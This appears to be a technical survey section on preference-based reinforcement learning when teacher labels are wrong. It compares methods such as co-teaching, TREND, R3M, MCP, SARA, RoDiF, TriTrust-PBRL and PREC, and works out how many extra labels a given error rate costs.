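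Priors can also mislead. GPT-5's reward for Walker gives half the maximum for standing still at the right height, so the correction first has to cancel part of that reward. On the locomotion tasks, the language prior led to slower learning than a simple penalty for leaning over. An extreme test reversed the sign of the proxy, so it rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent still reached 100% success on Button Press, because the network learned to invert the prior, but on Door Unlock it learned more slowly than PEBBLE. The teacher made no errors in these tests. A misleading prior would probably do more harm if some labels were wrong, because only the labels can correct it.

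## Reward models that select labels for one another, with a few demonstrations

RIME filters labels using the reward model it is training, so a wrong label that the model has already learned passes the filter and reinforces the mistake. Researchers call this confirmation bias. One remedy is to train several reward models and have each select labels for another, in the hope that they haven't all learned the same wrong labels.

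Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, measured the problem in reward models for chatbots, which learn from preferences between written answers. They reversed 40% of the training labels and tested how often each model picked the better answer on a separate benchmark. Ordinary training reached 64.4%, and a model that filtered each batch by its own loss reached 67.6%. A model that trained on every pair, starting with the clearest, reached 71.5%.

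### Co-teaching

The idea of exchanging labels comes from image classification. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks that start from different random weights. For each small batch of images, each network selects the labels on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on that selection. Han and colleagues compare this to students marking exam papers, who find a classmate's mistakes more easily than their own.

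Co-teaching keeps every label at first, because the networks haven't yet memorised the wrong ones. Over the first ten passes through the data, it discards a steadily larger share of labels until that share equals the error rate, which the method assumes is known.

The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The middle column gives the results for MentorNet, a method in which a single network's selection errors feed back into its own training.

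| Wrong labels | No selection | Own selection | Exchanged selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over the other nine classes | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| 50%, spread over the other nine classes | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| 45%, all in one other class | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |

The exchange helped most in the last row, where each class was mislabeled as only one other class, nearly as often as it was labeled correctly. Preference labels resemble this case because a comparison without ties has only one wrong answer.

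Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out when low losses reliably identify correct labels. Correct labels must outnumber each kind of wrong label, and the network must be close to an ideal network, one that minimises the expected loss on labels with the same errors. For preferences with a uniform error rate ε, the ideal network gives the correct answer a probability of 1 − ε. The theorem then requires every prediction to be within

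$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon$$

of the ideal one. The margin is 0.3 when 20% of labels are wrong but only 0.1 when 40% are. Gui and colleagues expect a real network to meet the condition for only some examples, so the selection will still contain mistakes.

### Three reward models in a ring

*TREND* applies co-teaching to PbRL under the name tri-teaching. It uses the three reward models that PEBBLE already trains, so having them select labels for one another needs little extra computation. The models never vote, so the paper's argument that an odd number avoids ties gives no reason to prefer three models to two.

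Each update has three steps.

1. All three models compute the cross-entropy loss of every label in a batch.
2. Each model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest losses.
3. Model 1's selection trains model 2, model 2's trains model 3, and model 3's trains model 1.

In symbols, the labels that model j selects for model k are

$$\mathcal{D}_{k\leftarrow j} = \underset{\bar{\mathcal{D}}\subseteq\mathcal{D},\;|\bar{\mathcal{D}}|\ge\gamma|\mathcal{D}|}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}_{\psi_j}(\bar{\mathcal{D}}), \qquad (k,j)\in\{(2,1),(3,2),(1,3)\}$$

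Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the batch, $\mathcal{L}_{\psi_j}$ is model j's average loss on a selection, and γ (unrelated to the discount factor) is the share of the batch selected. This share is fixed at 0.6, whereas RIME's thresholds can drop any number of labels.

Suppose a batch has ten labels, of which G, H, I and J are wrong. The table gives each model's losses, with its six lowest in bold.

| Label | Correct? | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
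|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | **0.20** | **0.30** | **0.40** |
| B | Yes | **0.35** | **0.40** | 0.80 |
| C | Yes | **0.45** | 0.90 | **0.30** |
| D | Yes | **0.60** | **0.25** | **0.50** |
| E | Yes | **0.70** | **0.55** | **0.60** |
| F | Yes | 1.10 | **0.65** | **0.45** |
| G | No | **0.50** | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| H | No | 1.30 | **0.50** | 1.50 |
| I | No | 1.60 | 1.20 | **0.70** |
| J | No | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

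Each selection contains five correct labels and one wrong one, so the share of correct labels rises from 60% to 83%. Model 1 has partly learned the wrong label G. If it selected its own labels, it would train on G again. In the ring, it trains on model 3's selection (A, C, D, E, F and I) instead. That selection leaves out G, so training on it may correct the mistake.

However, the wrong label now trains model 2, which gives it a probability of only 0.25, so its pull on model 2 is 0.75, almost twice the 0.39 it would have had on model 1. Han and colleagues expect the receiving network to weaken such errors, because networks are slow to memorise wrong labels. If model 2 does learn G, it will start to select G for model 3, and the error can spread around the ring until all three models have learned it and no selection removes it.

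### Keeping the models different

The exchange therefore works only while the models make different mistakes. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits and found that co-teaching gradually made their predictions alike. Exchanging labels is then no better than each network selecting its own. So they keep only the examples for which the networks predict different classes, and exchange the low-loss labels among these.

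*TREND* instead relies on different starting weights and a different order of examples to keep its three models different. This may not be enough, since co-teaching's networks also started from different weights and still became more alike. Disagreement sampling could help, because each feedback session adds pairs on which the three models differ, whereas co-teaching's image datasets stayed the same throughout training. The paper doesn't report how different its models remained.

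Zhang and colleagues describe another risk, which is that one model may fall behind and pass its errors to the other. They show both models the clearest pairs first so that the two learn at a similar pace. With 40% of labels reversed, exchanging labels alone reached 72.3% accuracy, and adding this ordering raised it to 74.4%. The two models therefore seem to work better together when they have similar ability but make different errors.

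### Imitating a few demonstrations

TREND's second defence is a small number of expert demonstrations, which are recordings of successful attempts at the task. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had already combined demonstrations with preferences on nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that are hard to explore, agents made no progress from preferences alone, even with an error-free simulated teacher. On the games where demonstrations helped most, just a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved scores significantly. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly.

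*TREND* uses one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. They replace PEBBLE's exploration phase with behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. The copying continues during preference learning. At first half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, and this falls to a quarter over the first 50,000 steps. The policy minimises

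$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAC}} + 4\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{expert}}\,\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual SAC loss on the agent's own experience, which depends on the learned reward. Wrong labels can distort this loss but not the second term, which keeps drawing the policy towards the expert's actions. A policy that starts by imitating the expert also produces more useful clips for the teacher to compare.

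The demonstrations don't train the reward models directly. Ibarz and colleagues did train on demonstrations, by pairing clips of early behaviour with demonstration clips and automatically labelling the demonstration as better. This improved results on three games that are hard to explore but worsened them in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor. With an error-prone teacher, such pairs could be an easy source of mostly correct labels.

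### Results with up to 40% of labels reversed

The experiments in *TREND* cover the three robot-arm tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels reversed, each with five random seeds. The baselines were PEBBLE and RIME, both given the same demonstrations, and an agent that only imitated the expert. TREND beat all three at every error rate. At 40%, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on every task and led the methods with the same demonstrations by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer.

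The paper also tests the two components separately on Button Press with 40% errors. The success rates are approximate because they come from learning curves.

| Reward learning | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, all labels | Complete failure | Some success, but weak |
| Tri-teaching | About 40% | About 90% |

Selection and demonstrations seem to matter about equally here. Tri-teaching added 40 points without a demonstration, and the demonstration then added another 50. If the lead of nearly 40 points is over the best competing method, selection adds about as much with a demonstration as without one. The paper gives no such breakdown for Drawer Open or Hammer, so the balance could differ on harder tasks.

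RIME may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. According to the paper, RIME received demonstrations in the same way as TREND, where they replace the exploration phase. RIME may therefore have lost the benefit of its warm start, which depends on that phase.

In self-teaching, each model trains on its own low-loss labels. On Hammer with 40% errors, this did better than PEBBLE but worse than the ring. This result is the most direct evidence that exchanging labels between models helps, though it covers only one task and one error rate.

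Tri-teaching also raised the share of correct labels in Hammer's training data from 60% to about 80%. It keeps 60 of every 100 labels, about 48 correct and 12 wrong, so it drops about 70% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones. The baseline, PEBBLE, doesn't filter labels, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the exchange between models. In Zhang and colleagues' chatbot experiments, the exchange only modestly improved the detection of wrong labels. Of the 40% of labels with the highest losses, 83% were wrong under their full method and 78% under ordinary training.

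Other researchers have yet to confirm TREND's results. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested RIME and several other methods in 2026 but left out TREND because it had no open-source code.

### Guessing the share of correct labels

TREND keeps 60% of the labels, which is exactly the share that is correct when 40% are wrong, the highest error rate tested. When only 20% are wrong, keeping 60% discards at least a quarter of the correct labels. TREND still did well at that error rate, but in practice users would have to guess the right share to keep.

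Gui and colleagues recommend keeping slightly fewer labels than the number that are correct. Their formula keeps 76%, 64% and 52% of labels at error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. Yu and colleagues also advise keeping fewer labels than are estimated to be correct, because estimates of the error rate tend to be inaccurate.

The effect of misjudging the share of wrong labels varies between studies. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Han and colleagues, 45% of labels were wrong. Accuracy was 88% when they dropped 45% of all labels, 98% when they dropped 56%, and 69% when they dropped 68%. Zhang and colleagues got their best result by dropping fewer labels than were wrong. With 40% of labels reversed, their accuracy was 74.4% when they dropped 30% and 69.8% when they dropped 40%.

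*TREND* tested selecting 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% of the labels on Hammer with 40% errors. Performance was fairly stable but could fall at either end of this range. All four values are within ten points of the true share of correct labels, 60%, so the test gives little evidence of how the method performs when that share is badly misjudged.

Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the error rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data. For a Button Press run with 10,000 labels, that is 500 comparisons, which give a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the true error rate is 40%. For a Walker run with 500 labels, it is only 25 comparisons, and the standard error at the same error rate is about 10 points. Both standard errors assume that the second set of labels is correct.

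## Methods that keep every comparison

RIME and TREND both select which labels to drop, and any correct label they drop is wasted. Other methods train on all the comparisons but limit how much any one of them can affect the result. Some change the loss, while others combine many comparisons before learning from them. When several teachers supply the labels, a method can also learn how much weight to give each teacher's labels.

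### A cap on each label's pull

R3M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gives every comparison its own correction term. Let d be the predicted total reward of the clip the teacher preferred, minus that of the other clip. The Bradley–Terry probability of the teacher's answer is then σ(d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). R3M changes this probability to σ(d + c), where c is the correction, and minimises

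$$-\ln \sigma(d + c) + \lambda\,|c|$$

A large correction can account for a surprising label without any change to the reward model. A penalty on corrections, with weight λ between 0 and 1, keeps them at zero for labels the model already fits well.

The best correction follows in three steps.

1. A negative c makes the teacher's answer less likely and also costs a penalty, so the best c is zero or positive.
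2. For positive c, the loss changes with c at the rate λ − (1 − σ(d + c)). This is zero when σ(d + c) = 1 − λ.
3. Solving for c gives

$$c^* = \max\Big(0,\; \ln\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\big) - d\Big)$$

A label's pull on the predicted reward gap is 1 minus the probability of the teacher's answer. When the correction is positive, that probability is exactly 1 − λ, so the pull is λ, the maximum for any label. The table shows the effect for λ = 0.3.

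| Model's probability for the teacher's answer | Pull with cross-entropy | Correction | Pull with R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.85 | 0.30 |

In the earlier example of a pair that differs by 2, R3M reduces the pull of a reversed label from 7 times that of a correct label to 2.5 times. The cap also slows learning from correct labels that the model can't yet predict, as the second row shows. With λ = 0.1, the cap applies to every label with a probability below 90%, which includes all labels at the start of training.

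The cap also changes the score gap the model learns between two clips when labels conflict. With ten near-identical pairs, three of them with reversed labels, cross-entropy training scores the better clip 0.85 higher. R3M with λ = 0.3 scores it 1.9 higher, so the wrong labels shrink the gap less. If the three reversed labels come from the Stoc teacher, however, 0.85 is the true gap and R3M overestimates it.

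### What R3M's guarantee covers

The paper proves a bound on the error of the learned reward for one-step decision problems with finitely many states and actions. With n labels, s of them corrupted, and m combinations of state and action, the average squared error in the predicted reward gaps is at most

$$\frac{4}{\kappa^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C\,m}{n}\right)$$

where C and κ are constants. The bound shrinks to zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, 100 wrong labels in 10,000 could grow to 1,000 in a million, which lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.1%.

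A teacher with a constant error rate violates this condition. At a 10% error rate, 4s/n stays at 0.4 however many labels the teacher gives. Since κ is at most 1/4, the bound never falls below 25.6, which allows a typical error of about 5 in each reward gap. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* makes the more realistic assumption that a fixed share of the comparisons is corrupt, and seeks guarantees for that case.

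R3M's theorem also gives no reason to prefer R3M to ordinary training. The theorem sets the penalty weight to 1/n in a loss averaged over n labels, which is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula for c*. At that value the correction is zero for every label, so the bound applies to plain cross-entropy. The evidence for the cap therefore comes only from the experiments.

### R3M on simulated robots

The experiments use three locomotion tasks from the PyBullet simulator, with ten runs per setting and PPO as the learning algorithm. Scores are returns divided by those of an agent trained on the true reward. The harshest teacher, called irrational, reverses the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward gaps in each batch of 64. Once the model has learned something, these labels produce the largest gradients under cross-entropy.

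| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah: cross-entropy / R3M | Ant: cross-entropy / R3M | Hopper: cross-entropy / R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M scored higher in eight of these nine cases, but the difference exceeded twice its standard error only on Ant at the two lower error rates. Both methods failed when a quarter of the labels were reversed. The cap limits the influence of each wrong label, but 16 wrong labels per batch can still outweigh the rest when they all fall on the comparisons with the clearest differences.

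R3M also beat cross-entropy with the stochastic and myopic teachers. On Hopper, it raised the score from 0.41 to 0.65 with a stochastic teacher that divides reward gaps by 2. On HalfCheetah, it raised the score from 0.69 to 0.79 with a myopic teacher whose discount factor is 0.3. This discount factor puts 70% of the weight on the last of a clip's 16 steps, which makes the teacher much more short-sighted than B-Pref's.

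Part of R3M's lead may come from tuning. The researchers chose the settings for each task and teacher by the agent's return, and for R3M they also searched over nine values of λ. On HalfCheetah and Ant, they searched 81 combinations for R3M and nine for cross-entropy. The chosen λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 with no clear pattern, so a user without access to the true return would have trouble picking it. Values close to the chosen one also beat cross-entropy in the paper's sensitivity test, which used one myopic teacher.

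The stochastic and irrational tests also compared single steps, which makes the reward easier to infer, so these results may not carry over to B-Pref's longer segments.

### Blending comparisons

Another way to weaken a wrong label is to average it with others. In *Mixing corrupted preferences for robust and feedback-efficient preference-based reinforcement learning*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called MCP. It creates a new comparison from two labelled ones by taking a weighted average of their clips and labels. If the labels are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the first comparison has a weight of 0.7, the new label is (0.7, 0.3). The reward model then trains on the new comparison with the usual loss.

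Blending spreads errors out but doesn't remove them. If 20% of labels are wrong, 64% of random blends contain no wrong label, 32% contain one and 4% contain two. Wrong labels therefore affect more training examples than they would without blending, but most of those examples are partly right. The network also sees different blends over time, which should make it harder to memorise any single wrong label.

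Other researchers found little benefit from MCP when the errors came from one consistently wrong teacher. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) ran MCP on Sweep Into with four teachers, one of whom preferred the worse clip. MCP's success rate stayed near zero, as did PEBBLE's. When that teacher answered at random instead, MCP learned the task but finished below RIME.

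### Rewarding similarity to preferred behaviour

SARA, the method in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, breaks up the compared pairs and puts all the clips that teachers preferred into one set and all the clips they rejected into another. Tied clips go into both. A wrong label puts both of its clips in the wrong sets, but such clips are a small minority in each set if most labels are right.

Training works on these sets as follows.

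1. A transformer, a network that can weigh the parts of its input against one another, turns each clip into a vector.
2. The program randomly splits the preferred clips into two groups, and does the same with the rejected clips.
3. A second transformer combines the vectors in each group into a single vector, which gives two vectors for preferred behaviour, $z_p^1$ and $z_p^2$, and two for rejected behaviour, $z_n^1$ and $z_n^2$.
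4. The loss draws the two vectors of the same kind together and pushes the different kinds apart. For the first preferred group it is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_p^2)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_p^2)/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_n^1)/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_p^1, z_n^2)/\tau}}$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The parameter τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The groups change on every pass through the data, so the network can't rely on any particular combination of clips. After training, SARA encodes the whole preferred set as one fixed vector $z_p^*$. The reward at time t is $\cos(z_t, z_p^*)$, where $z_t$ encodes the agent's behaviour up to that point.

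Splitting the pairs also discards information. If a teacher compares two poor clips, the slightly better one enters the preferred set alongside clips of excellent behaviour. This could be a serious problem in PEBBLE's early feedback sessions, when most clips are poor, but the researchers tested SARA only in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and collects no experience of its own.

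The tests used 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per task, and the researchers reversed a share of these labels at random. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, a transformer reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry loss. They ran Preference Transformer with and without ADT, which drops the labels with the largest losses. The table averages scores over six locomotion and kitchen tasks with eight runs each. Expert behaviour scores about 100, and an agent trained on the true reward averaged 76.

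| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer + ADT | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 71 |

SARA had almost no advantage over Preference Transformer until 20% of the labels were wrong, when it led by about 10 points. Reversing 10% of the labels didn't lower Preference Transformer's average, but it greatly lowered PEBBLE's performance on Quadruped.

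The set-based encoding seems to matter. In an ablation, the researchers trained the encoder on individual clips and then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the result. With 20% errors, this version scored 64 to SARA's 83 on a mixed-quality Hopper dataset, and 57 to SARA's 76 on a similar Walker dataset. The two versions did about equally well on datasets with many expert recordings.

Returns are a weak test of the reward in these experiments, because the recorded behaviour already limits what the agent can learn. On one kitchen dataset with 40% errors, the rewards from Preference Transformer with ADT had a correlation of −0.49 with the true rewards, yet an agent trained on them scored 46, compared with 54 for one trained on the true rewards. SARA's rewards do get worse as errors increase. On the mixed-quality Walker dataset, their correlation with the true rewards fell from 0.73 with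 the original labels to 0.56 at 20% errors and 0.32 at 40%. Preference Transformer's fell from 0.34 to 0.19 and 0.04.

### Letting the policy violate some preferences

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) does not train a reward model. It starts with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. Such policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations, and may pick up several ways to do a task. RoDiF uses preferences to make the policy favour one of these ways, for example passing an obstacle on the left.

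For each step of a compared pair, RoDiF measures how much more the current policy favours the preferred action than the original policy did, and subtracts the same measure for the rejected action. A sigmoid function turns the difference into a vote v between 0 and 1. A vote near 1 means that the policy agrees with the label. With N votes in total, the loss is approximately

$$-\ln \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i - (1-\gamma)N\Big)$$

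Here γ, which is unrelated to the discount factor, is an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels. The goal of standard training is to satisfy every preference, so a single wrong label may rule out the correct policy. RoDiF requires only that the votes add up to at least (1 − γ)N.

Two features of this loss limit the influence of wrong labels. Each vote's pull is proportional to v(1 − v), as with the MAE loss, so a label that the policy strongly contradicts has little effect. The loss also flattens once the total passes the threshold. With 10,000 votes and γ = 0.3, training continues until the total is about 7,000, and at 7,005 every pull has shrunk by more than 99%. The method therefore depends on the policy learning the correct labels first, as the small-loss rule does.

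The value of γ has to be at least the true error rate but below 0.5. If 20% of labels are wrong and γ is 0.1, the policy can reach the threshold only by satisfying at least half of the wrong labels. The upper limit comes from the start of training, when the policy is the same as the original, so every vote is 0.5 and the total is N/2. With γ = 0.8 the threshold is only 0.2N, which the total already exceeds, so there is almost nothing left to learn from. This probably explains why performance dropped at that value in the paper's sensitivity test.

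Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated manipulation tasks. The table shows how often, in percent, the robot did each task in the preferred way.

| Task | Before training | No errors | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 20 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Push blocks | 20 | 68 | 75 | 66 |
| Sort blocks | 23 | 38 | 34 | 33 |
| Align a box | 82 | 90 | 89 | 86 |
| Stack blocks | 26 | 52 | 43 | 41 |

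RoDiF lost little when labels were wrong. The standard loss did about as well without errors but got worse as errors increased. But on the first two tasks, the researchers raised γ in line with the true error rate, which a user wouldn't know. They fixed it at 0.45 on the other three. CPO, a competing method, was equally stable on the obstacle task, at 69% without errors and 71% with 30% of labels reversed. RoDiF already led CPO with clean labels, so its lead isn't evidence of greater robustness.

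The dataset's design also made errors easier to overcome. The researchers paired every preferred recording with every rejected one, then reversed some of the pairs. With ten recordings of each kind, each recording would appear in ten pairs, and at an error rate of 30%, the chance that most of its labels are wrong would be about 5%. A PEBBLE run mostly compares different clips, so fewer correct labels offset each wrong one.

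### Learning how far to trust each teacher

When several teachers label the clips, a method can use the identity of the teacher behind each label. Hosseini and colleagues call their method TriTrust-PBRL because it can trust a teacher, ignore one or reverse one's answers. It adds a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each teacher k to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^0))\big)$$

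Here $\hat R$ is a clip's total predicted reward. All teachers share one reward model, which is trained jointly with the trust values. If a teacher's trust value is positive, the teacher's answers count as evidence for the reward. If it is zero, the answers have no effect, and if it is negative, they count in reverse.

Suppose the reward model is right and the two clips in every pair differ by 2 in reward. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(2\alpha_k)$ equals the share of pairs the teacher gets right. A teacher who is right 80% of the time gets a trust of 0.69, one who guesses at random gets 0, and one who is right 20% of the time gets −0.69, so the last teacher is as informative as the first. A filter such as RIME's can drop the last teacher's labels or reverse a few of them, but it evaluates each label separately and can't use the teacher's record.

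Hosseini and colleagues added two safeguards. The program divides all trust values by the largest one, so the overall scale can't drift. It also gives the labels of low-trust teachers less weight when it trains the reward model. On Walker with two reliable teachers, two random ones and one that reversed its answers, the full method held a return of about 950, while a version without the second safeguard levelled off at 550.

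The experiments combined TriTrust-PBRL with PEBBLE and compared it with PEBBLE alone, RIME and MCP. Each method had ten runs, with four teachers labelling different pairs. When the fourth teacher reversed its preferences, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded on Sweep Into about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as RIME. On Cheetah, it reached a return of about 800, compared with 570 for RIME, the best of the other methods. The differences were smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random.

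These results show the value of knowing which teacher gave each label, information that the other three methods don't use. An older model from research on crowd labels uses it differently, by estimating the probability that each teacher answers correctly. On the Walker test with five teachers, this model learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 and dropped to about 700 near the end.

A reversing teacher can be more useful than a random one. In a Walker test with 500 comparisons, two reliable teachers and three random ones led to a return of 263. Replacing one random teacher with a reversing one raised the return to 533. The average gain over four such replacements was 98 points.

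### When a consistently wrong teacher is detectable

The labels alone aren't enough to determine which teachers are right. If the program reverses the sign of every reward and every trust value, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. It can therefore fit the labels equally well by trusting the reliable teachers or by trusting the reversing teachers, and in the second case it trains the agent to do the opposite of the task. A single teacher who always prefers the worse clip produces the same labels as a perfect teacher of the opposite task, so no method can detect the error from those labels.

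With several teachers, TriTrust-PBRL relies on the majority. It starts with equal trust in every teacher and a reward model that predicts zero for every state. The first updates therefore follow the direction that most labels support, and the trust values then diverge according to how well each teacher agrees with that direction. If the reward model starts with large random predictions instead, the method may come to trust whichever teachers happen to agree with those predictions.

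Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data without an agent, with four teachers and 200 runs per setting. The table gives the share of runs in which the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Teachers | Reward model starts at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversing | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversing | 0% | 62.5% |

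When training starts at zero, the outcome follows the majority, whether or not the majority is right. In a larger test with ten teachers, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered reversing ones, and did no better than chance when the numbers were equal. Random teachers mattered little because their answers favour neither direction. The low success rates with a large random start are harder to explain, since an arbitrary starting direction should be right about half the time. Smaller random starts, like those of an ordinary network, still succeeded at least 92% of the time when most teachers were reliable.

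Each teacher in these tests gave the same number of labels. The first updates weight all labels equally, so a teacher that reverses its labels and answers very often could presumably have more influence on those updates than several reliable teachers that answer less often.

The teacher also has to be consistently wrong for the method to reverse its labels. When the fourth teacher reversed only 25% or 50% of its answers, its trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the program mostly ignored its labels instead of reversing them. A single trust value also can't describe a teacher who judges walking well but judges falls badly. And if all the teachers are short-sighted in the same way as Myopic, they agree, and the method gives them all positive trust. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside information to determine the direction of the reward. A few comparisons with known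 answers, such as walking against lying on the ground, might be enough.

### Errors and differences in taste

A teacher who consistently disagrees with the others may have different preferences. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing such a teacher's answers could override a legitimate minority view. Kim and colleagues' method, PREC, assumes that users want different things. It groups users with similar preferences and trains one reward model and one policy for each group. Users rate single clips instead of comparing them, and PREC keeps every rating.

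PREC first trains a network on everyone's recorded behaviour to predict how the state changes after each action. This step uses no ratings, so wrong ratings can't affect it. The program then freezes the network, adds a small reward model for each group and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each user to the group whose reward model gives that user's ratings the highest probability.
2. Retrain each group's reward model on its members' ratings, with ratings from everyone else at 5% of the weight.

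The small weight for outsiders keeps a reward model from overfitting when its group has only a few members. Pooling many ratings also makes the assignment of users to groups fairly insensitive to individual errors. If one group's model gives a user's ratings a geometric mean probability of 0.7 and another's gives 0.6, the likelihood of 50 ratings is about 2,200 times higher under the first model.

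Kim and colleagues simulated 30 users who put different weights on three qualities, including stability and energy efficiency. They measured how well the groups were separated with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separated. With five groups and 50 ratings per user, PREC scored 0.54, and the best alternative scored 0.27 even though it had access to the three true qualities. With only two groups, the scores were similar, at 0.64 and 0.62.

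The policies trained on three or five groups also satisfied users better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user, and this advantage mostly remained under both the milder and the stronger simulated faults. On Hopper, the pretrained network helped more than the 5% weighting. Average satisfaction there was 0.77 with both, 0.75 without the weighting and 0.64 without the pretraining.

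PREC doesn't distinguish users who are wrong from users with unusual taste. If several users consistently rated falling as good, PREC would probably group them and train a policy to fall. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also learns several reward models from conflicting labels, but combines them according to the clip instead of the user.

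## How many extra labels errors cost, and where recovery stops

A user can collect more labels so that the correct ones outvote the wrong ones, instead of filtering the wrong ones or giving them less weight. In principle, this works for uniform errors at any rate below 50%. If a teacher reverses 30% of its answers, about 700 out of 1,000 answers to the same question still favour the better clip. With unlimited answers about every pair, the majority would put all the clips in the right order. Uniform errors do harm because real runs have few labels, so it matters how many more labels a given error rate requires.

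### The price of a uniform error rate

Let p be the probability that the teacher prefers the better clip before any flip. If the teacher then reverses its answer with probability ε, the label favours the better clip with probability

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

An error rate of ε multiplies the better clip's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, so the lead stays positive as long as ε is below one half.

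Averaging over n labels shrinks random error in proportion to 1/√n. At ε = 0.3, the lead is 1 − 2ε = 40% of its original size, so the random error must also fall to 40% of its original size, which takes 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Error rate | Remaining lead | Label cost | Labels per pair for a 95% chance of a correct majority |
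|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 3 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 7 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 15 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | About 65 |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times | About 270 |

The last column assumes that the teacher's only errors are the flips. No PbRL algorithm queries the same pair 15 times, so the reward model has to pool the labels of similar pairs, and the formula is only a rough guide.

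Research on language models arrives at the same factor. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) bounds the error of a model with d parameters, trained on n randomly flipped preferences, by a term proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Keeping this term constant again takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

If the error rate is known, a simple correction removes the bias from the labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) shifts and rescales labels that a program has flipped to protect people's privacy. At a flip rate of 30%, a label of 1 becomes 1.75 and a label of 0 becomes −0.75. When the true label is 1, the corrected labels average 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1. They also vary more, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. According to *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), random flipping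 already reaches the theoretical lower bound on error for private labels. Some algorithms need fewer extra labels than others, but in the worst case every algorithm needs some minimum number of them.

### Errors that more labels don't remove

The calculation doesn't cover the Myopic teacher, whose errors are systematic. If Myopic gets 10% of pairs wrong, it mislabels those pairs every time, so asking it for more labels can't correct the errors.

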